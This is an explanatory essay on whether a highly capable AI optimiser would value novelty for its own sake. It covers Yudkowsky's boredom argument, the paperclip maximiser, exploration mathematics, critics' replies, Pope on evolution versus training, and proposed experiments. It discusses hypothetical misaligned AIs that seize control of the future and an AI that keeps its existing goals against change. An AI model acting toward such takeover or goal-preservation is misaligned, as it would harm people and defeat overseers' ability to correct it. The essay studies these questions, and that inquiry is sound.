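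Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they used general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999, with no person directing them, and that they finished in 30 hours. This was about nine times as fast as the first time, but the team was much larger and the model newer, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

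Similarity between agents does little harm in work like this. Agents proving different theorems don't need different ideas about the same theorem, and the computer rejects any proof with a gap. Mathematicians had also already worked out the approach. An unsolved problem may have no known division into parts, and then a team needs different ideas about where to start.

A single leader also suits current agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as lasting equals with no clear hierarchy. But a leader decides what every other agent works on based on its own view of the problem, so an approach it overlooks may get no attention.

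*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a looser arrangement. Each island has one agent, which works on the whole problem throughout the search, runs its own experiments and remembers what it has tried. The agent occasionally sees the best programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. The agents' separate histories may keep their work different for longer than random sampling would. But if every agent adopts the best program it sees, the islands could still converge on one solution, as Barkoczi and Galesic's simulated groups did when their members copied the best performer.

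## Whether an optimiser would value novelty for its own sake

Something has instrumental value to an agent if it helps the agent get something else, and terminal value if the agent wants it for its own sake. In an example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone gives their sister penicillin to save her life. The giver values the penicillin only as a means and her life for its own sake, but would still withhold the penicillin if saving her somehow destroyed the Earth, because one terminal value can outweigh another. Similarly, an agent might value novelty for its own sake and still give it up when it conflicted with something the agent valued more.

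Agents that learn to explore from reward alone need only value new information as a means to more reward. People have long disagreed about whether a far more capable AI would want novelty for its own sake, and they care because such an AI might decide what most of the future contains.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known argument that an optimiser would not value novelty for its own sake. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom as one of the three most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. By boredom he means that people tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if its colours change slightly. They don't tire of breathing, which hardly varies, or of thinking, which covers an immense range of thoughts. They want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new, which is close to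 what Schmidhuber's reward for improvement measures.

The argument then has four steps.

1. Humans evolved boredom because it made their ancestors explore as well as exploit.
2. Evolution produced a feeling, not a calculation of when exploring pays. People now seek novelty even where it serves no further purpose, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception.
3. Exploring doesn't require that feeling. An agent can estimate what new information is worth to its goal and search only as much as the estimate justifies.
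4. An agent with a simple goal would therefore search while searching paid, then repeat the best method it had found.

Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it works hard to find better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As improvements get harder to find, it spends less time searching and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it has found.

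A small calculation shows how little exploring this might involve. Suppose each option has a fixed value, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and one try reveals it. An agent with T choices tries n options, then repeats the best of them. Its expected total is

n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

which is highest when n is about √(2(T + 1)) − 1.

| Choices in total | Options worth trying | Share of choices spent exploring | Average value of the best option found |
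|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.993 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.9993 |

A longer future justifies exploring more in total but for a smaller share of the time. In the two-arm game, testing the new arm stopped being worthwhile when too few pulls remained. Here the agent stops exploring with nearly all its choices left, because there is hardly anything better to find. Yudkowsky's argument depends mainly on this second reason for stopping, although he also wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time to use new discoveries.

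In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky writes that a mind with every human value except boredom might fill the universe with a single highly optimised experience, replayed forever. He concludes that the human demand for "a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake" is a peculiarity of our evolution that most possible minds would lack.

### Whether the search ever runs out

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because Yudkowsky gave it a search it could finish. The commenter argued that any agent that searches a large unexplored space efficiently will avoid going over the same ground, and called this tendency boredom. On this view, boredom is a universal instrumental value, which almost any agent with a goal will acquire without a designer adding it. A gold-mining agent would get bored of research that led nowhere, though not of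 digging profitable holes. The commenter also saw little sense in the idea of exploring first and exploiting afterwards, because expanding through a galaxy is such a large task and requires such slow experiments.

Yudkowsky said in an interview that the ideal solution to the exploration problem exists, and that it leads to a future people would find worthless. The commenter complained that he gave little argument for this. The table provides some, but only for a world where options have a maximum value and never change.

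Suppose instead that there is no maximum, and the best option found after n tries is worth √n on average. Ignoring what the tries themselves yield, an agent that explores first and then repeats its best option expects a total of

(T − n) × √n

This is highest when n is a third of T, however large T is. The agent then explores for a third of its existence, whereas the one in the table spent almost none of a long existence exploring. So the dispute depends partly on how quickly improvements run out in the world. But even this agent spends the other two-thirds of its existence repeating itself.

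Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if the world keeps changing. In Agrawal and colleagues' model of boredom, an arm whose reward keeps drifting becomes worth checking again, however often the player has checked it. An agent in such a world never finishes exploring, though it may settle into a routine of checking the same few things.

A second critic argues that boredom approximates the best possible algorithm for exploring. The critic says that fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, which mix many short moves with occasional very long ones, because this pattern is mathematically optimal. On this view, a superintelligent AI would have a better approximation, and so a better version of boredom. But a good search method doesn't determine how long an agent keeps searching. An AI could use the ideal pattern until it found what it wanted, then never search again.

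The critic also argues that some goals pose endless new problems. Some classes of question are provably undecidable, meaning no single program can answer every question in the class correctly. If such questions matter for filling the universe with paperclips, even a perfect paperclip maximiser will always have interesting mathematics left to do.

In reply, another commenter pointed to games played close to perfection. When a professional go player crushes a weak opponent, the final board is often a dull, regular grid. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and human players often can't recognise any idea behind the moves. The commenter describes the range of strategies as diamond-shaped, because beginners have few coherent strategies, intermediate players have many, and near-perfect players have fewer again. The same happens in speedruns, which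 are attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible. Finding the fastest route can be fascinating, but everyone repeats it afterwards.

The commenter notes that the lack of a general method for undecidable problems matters only if the hard cases come up and the agent can't avoid them. An engineer who can't prove that one design works can often choose another that is easier to check.

Their fixed rules make these games a favourable case for the reply. In go, which nobody has solved, advice from superhuman programs seems to have sped up innovation in opening moves. But the players are people, who compete with each other and may enjoy trying something new, so this doesn't show what two perfect programs would do.

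In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, the critic who raised undecidable problems tries to make the strongest case that a superintelligent AI would at least be interesting. A paperclip maximiser faces a rival AI that can flee from it forever at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The critic admits to helping the rival with a head start, but argues that if the universe contains many other intelligent beings, a paperclip maximiser must stay intelligent to deal with them.

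### Whether competition would preserve boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that minds without our dislike of repetition would fail to thrive and would die out. He replies that evolution often gives creatures an unconditional feeling about something that was useful as a means, and that other minds can explore efficiently without such a feeling.

Another critic objects that this reply explains how a mind could lack boredom, but not how that mind would survive against others that kept learning. The critic suspects that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that takes control too quickly to have competitors. If many intelligent agents keep changing the world around each other, the critic argues, only those that keep adapting will stay powerful, so it would be better to preserve competition than to try to build boredom into a machine.

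The critic's evidence is that spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem able to live monotonous lives, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from monotony. Animals that get bored tend to live longer, have fewer offspring and cope with a wider range of conditions, so they depend more on learning. The pattern is plausible, but the critic identified the animals that don't get bored largely by how little they move, and a sea urchin's stillness is weak evidence of what it would prefer.

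Competition also doesn't always reward intelligence. The commenter who described the diamond points out that thinking uses resources. In contests between small self-copying programs, the winners are often simple ones that copy themselves or attack quickly. Where competition rewards learning, it rewards learning that helps an agent win. An agent that calculated the value of information accurately would do at least as well as one that sought novelty for its own sake, and better when the novelty was useless.

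Experiments can test part of this. Researchers could run a comparison like the Avida study's on learning agents, with some in fixed worlds, some in worlds that change on their own and some in worlds that rivals keep changing, all for long enough to exhaust the easy improvements. If exploration faded in the fixed worlds but continued among rivals, that would support both Yudkowsky's account of a lone maximiser and his critic's account of competition. It wouldn't show whether technology as a whole has a limit that a very advanced civilisation would reach.

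### Curiosity as a calculation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later argued, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a mind could investigate things without delighting in discovery. It could estimate the value of information and investigate when the estimate was high enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could investigate oddities without enjoying it, even when it can't say in advance what the information is for. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground for no reason and find buried treasure, but people aren't equally curious about everything. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, and the fact that their hand is still attached to their wrist not curious at all. These instincts reflect what was worth investigating in the past. Another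 mind could study the same history, see that some kinds of oddity often turn out to matter, and set aside time to investigate them.

Such a mind could also correct mistakes that people make when curiosity guides them. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. Students often find the mathematics of how lightning really works boring, although it is far more useful.

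They illustrate this with an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies available. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, never trying the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe it had found. During the search, an observer could easily mistakenly conclude that it valued novelty for its own sake.

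Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI without curiosity would have no reason to give itself the emotion. They compare this to taking a drug that makes a person feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't help the person get their shopping done, and they might end up opening and closing the door without going anywhere. Similarly, an AI that wants only titanium cubes would turn down an offer of happiness, because pursuing happiness would leave it with fewer cubes.

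But by the same reasoning, if agents judge changes to themselves by their present goals, an AI that already wants novelty for its own sake has reason to keep wanting it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, but accepts that it may not if it prefers the emotional way. The drives an AI acquires in training therefore matter a great deal, and Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain about what those will be. They allow that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". They also say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts about what to investigate, though they don't expect those instincts to match human curiosity.

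### A drive that fades

*A case for AI alignment being difficult* agrees with much of Yudkowsky's thinking but calls boredom a poor example of a human value, because it is "fairly high level and is instrumental to other values". It says avoiding pain would be a better example. It also suggests that human values overlap, so losing one might do less harm than *Value is Fragile* claims, just as a trained neural network can keep working after losing some of its neurons.

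A reader asked in what sense boredom is instrumental. In evolutionary terms, everything else is instrumental too, including friendship and the avoidance of pain. The reader argued that within a single life, people find boredom unpleasant in itself, so it works as part of the brain's reward system. The reader compared it to the fear of heights, which helps people stay alive, though they don't acquire it by working out that a fall would spoil their plans. They would have this fear even if they grew up somewhere it was useless.

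The post's writer replied that boredom is partly innate and partly learned, and that within a lifetime it helps people find useful things to do. The writer thought an AI that was otherwise like a human but never got bored would be bad at open-ended tasks, and so didn't worry about it taking over.

The reader thought almost the opposite, that a designer who wanted a human-like AI to be as capable as possible would give it innate boredom during its "childhood", then let the drive fade to nothing. By then the AI would have learned more flexible ways of deciding when to try something else. The writer agreed that instincts such as curiosity help most at the start of life and that learned goals can replace them later, but was unsure whether this would be a problem for human values.

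Researchers already do something similar when they train simple agents. Wang and colleagues rewarded varied choices at the start of their bandit training and removed that reward by the end, and their agents still explored well. Other designs keep a drive in place. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses a brain-inspired architecture with a module for innate drives such as curiosity. In the reader's scheme, a capable AI could go through a stage of human-like boredom and then lose it.

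### Whether evolution is a guide to training

The argument so far has used human evolution as an example of how a means can become an end. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to drawing any lessons about AI from evolution. He mainly argues against the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve, as human abilities did once culture took off, but he makes the same objection to predictions about what AI will value.

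His argument depends on how much faster animals learn within a lifetime than evolution changes them. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes. Almost everything each animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture let people pass some of their learning on, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could manage. By contrast, AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than into a slow outer process that designs learners and then deletes them.

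Evolution also couldn't correct what people learned to want. It shaped the brain's reward system, which doesn't reward reproductive success itself, but it couldn't intervene when someone learned to want something else. Pope says that each person who grows up today is a new training run in a new environment, rather than a system trained in the Stone Age and then released into the modern world. Given how evolution works, it is therefore unsurprising that people's values differ from reproductive success, and this gives no reason to expect a similar mismatch from AI training.

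He suggests a simpler rule for AI, that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Under this rule, a model would develop a habit of exploring where exploring was rewarded, but the rule doesn't predict whether it would want novelty anywhere else.

Pope's objection weakens Yudkowsky's argument about boredom less than it might seem to. Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain where human boredom came from, but he bases his prediction about the paperclip maximiser on the mathematics of searching. If AI training doesn't turn means into ends as evolution did, an AI is less likely to come to value novelty for its own sake in that way, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's conclusion.

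But Pope also says that most current models get their values and goals much more from their training data than from their design. People wrote most of that data, and many of them liked new places, stories and ideas. A language model could pick up a preference for novelty from their writing even if it was never rewarded for exploring. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser didn't learn from human writing, so the argument from its simple goal can't rule this out.

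Some AI training also has two levels of learning. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent loses what it learned about a task when its memory is wiped, much as the knowledge of the animals Pope describes is lost when they die. The resemblance is limited because training scores every choice the agent makes and can discourage useless exploration directly. Pope mentions experiments in which a related method performed about as well after researchers removed almost all of the learning at the inner level.

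One reader of Pope's critique *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* replied that Pope's arguments seemed to assume that developers are trying to give their AI good values. For instance, Pope recommends not rewarding bad behaviour, which helps only if developers know what to reward and choose to reward it. A developer who wanted an AI to value novelty would also have to decide which kinds of novelty count.

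### Telling a drive from a strategy

The small agents that researchers have tested behave more as if exploring were a strategy for earning reward than as if they valued novelty for its own sake. Mikulik and colleagues' agents played almost exactly as an ideal reward-seeker would, and Lange and Sprekeler's gave up searching when time was short. But a strategy learned for one lifetime can work badly in another, so some useless exploring may be only a habit left over from training.

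The last pull of a game can show how much an agent values novelty, because the agent can no longer use what it learns. If the agent expects an untried arm to yield 0.5 on average, researchers could raise the familiar arm's known reward in steps from 0.5 and record the reward at which the agent switches to it. An agent that switches at 0.5 places no value on novelty. If it keeps choosing the new arm until the familiar one yields 0.7, it gives up as much as 0.2 in expected reward for novelty.

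A single result wouldn't show whether an agent sought novelty because of a drive, a habit or a misunderstanding of the rules, a problem that also arose with the children in the horizon task. Researchers could therefore tell the agent that no later choice will depend on what it learns, check that it understands, and repeat the test in settings unlike its training. They could also train two copies of an agent, one with a novelty bonus and one without, and then train both for a long time on tasks where novelty never helps. If the copy trained with the bonus still gave up reward for novelty in unfamiliar settings, the bonus would have produced something more lasting than a strategy.

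The natural test for a language model is to compare versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A preference for novelty that was already present in the earlier version would probably have come from human text. If the preference appeared only during reinforcement learning, that would be better evidence that training on reward can make a model value novelty for its own sake, and not just as a way to get reward. A model's statements about its tastes would be weak evidence on their own, because it was trained on many people's descriptions of theirs.

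### Whether boredom-like behaviour is enough

Both sides could agree on how an AI would behave and still disagree about whether it had the value Yudkowsky wants to preserve. When the first commenter wrote that efficient searchers exhibit boredom, another asked whether that was like saying they feel hunger whenever they need to eat. The first commenter answered that only the behaviour matters, because the question is whether such agents would create a worthless future, and claimed to be an example of such an agent, whose boredom was as far as possible only instrumental.

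Yudkowsky's standard is harder to meet. An agent that replays one game level with slightly different colours produces something new in a sense, but nothing a person would count as novel. *In Praise of Boredom* describes hypothetical aliens with different standards for novelty. Those satisfied by a change of colour would seem repetitive to us. Others might be too easily bored to play any game long enough to become good at it, and might find one day of one human life enough to represent all human lives.

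*Value is Fragile* adds two cases in which part of what people value in discovery is missing. In the first, a mind constantly feels that it is making discoveries but makes none. In the second, the discoveries are real, but nobody is conscious of them or enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the second case is possible, and the critic who wrote about Lévy flights doubts it too. That critic argues only that a superintelligent AI would suit anyone who wanted only a future full of interesting things, and doesn't recommend building a paperclip maximiser.

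People may not value novelty in Yudkowsky's sense either. A commenter called Robin pointed out that many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. When they do want something new, such as a car or a promotion, they may want it for status rather than for what they expect to learn. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Others mentioned people who play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These players may notice finer details than a beginner does, enjoy the company of friends, or simply like repetition.

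Experiments can narrow this part of the dispute. In the guessing-game experiment, students left a game in which they could earn a perfect score and stayed longest where there was something to learn. They were guessing numbers on a computer, so they probably weren't seeking status. Researchers could offer people novelty that nobody else will ever know about, at various prices, with and without anything to learn from it. The results would show how much people want novelty and which kind. They wouldn't settle whether a universe that explored thoroughly for a million years and then repeated its best discovery forever would be a bad one.
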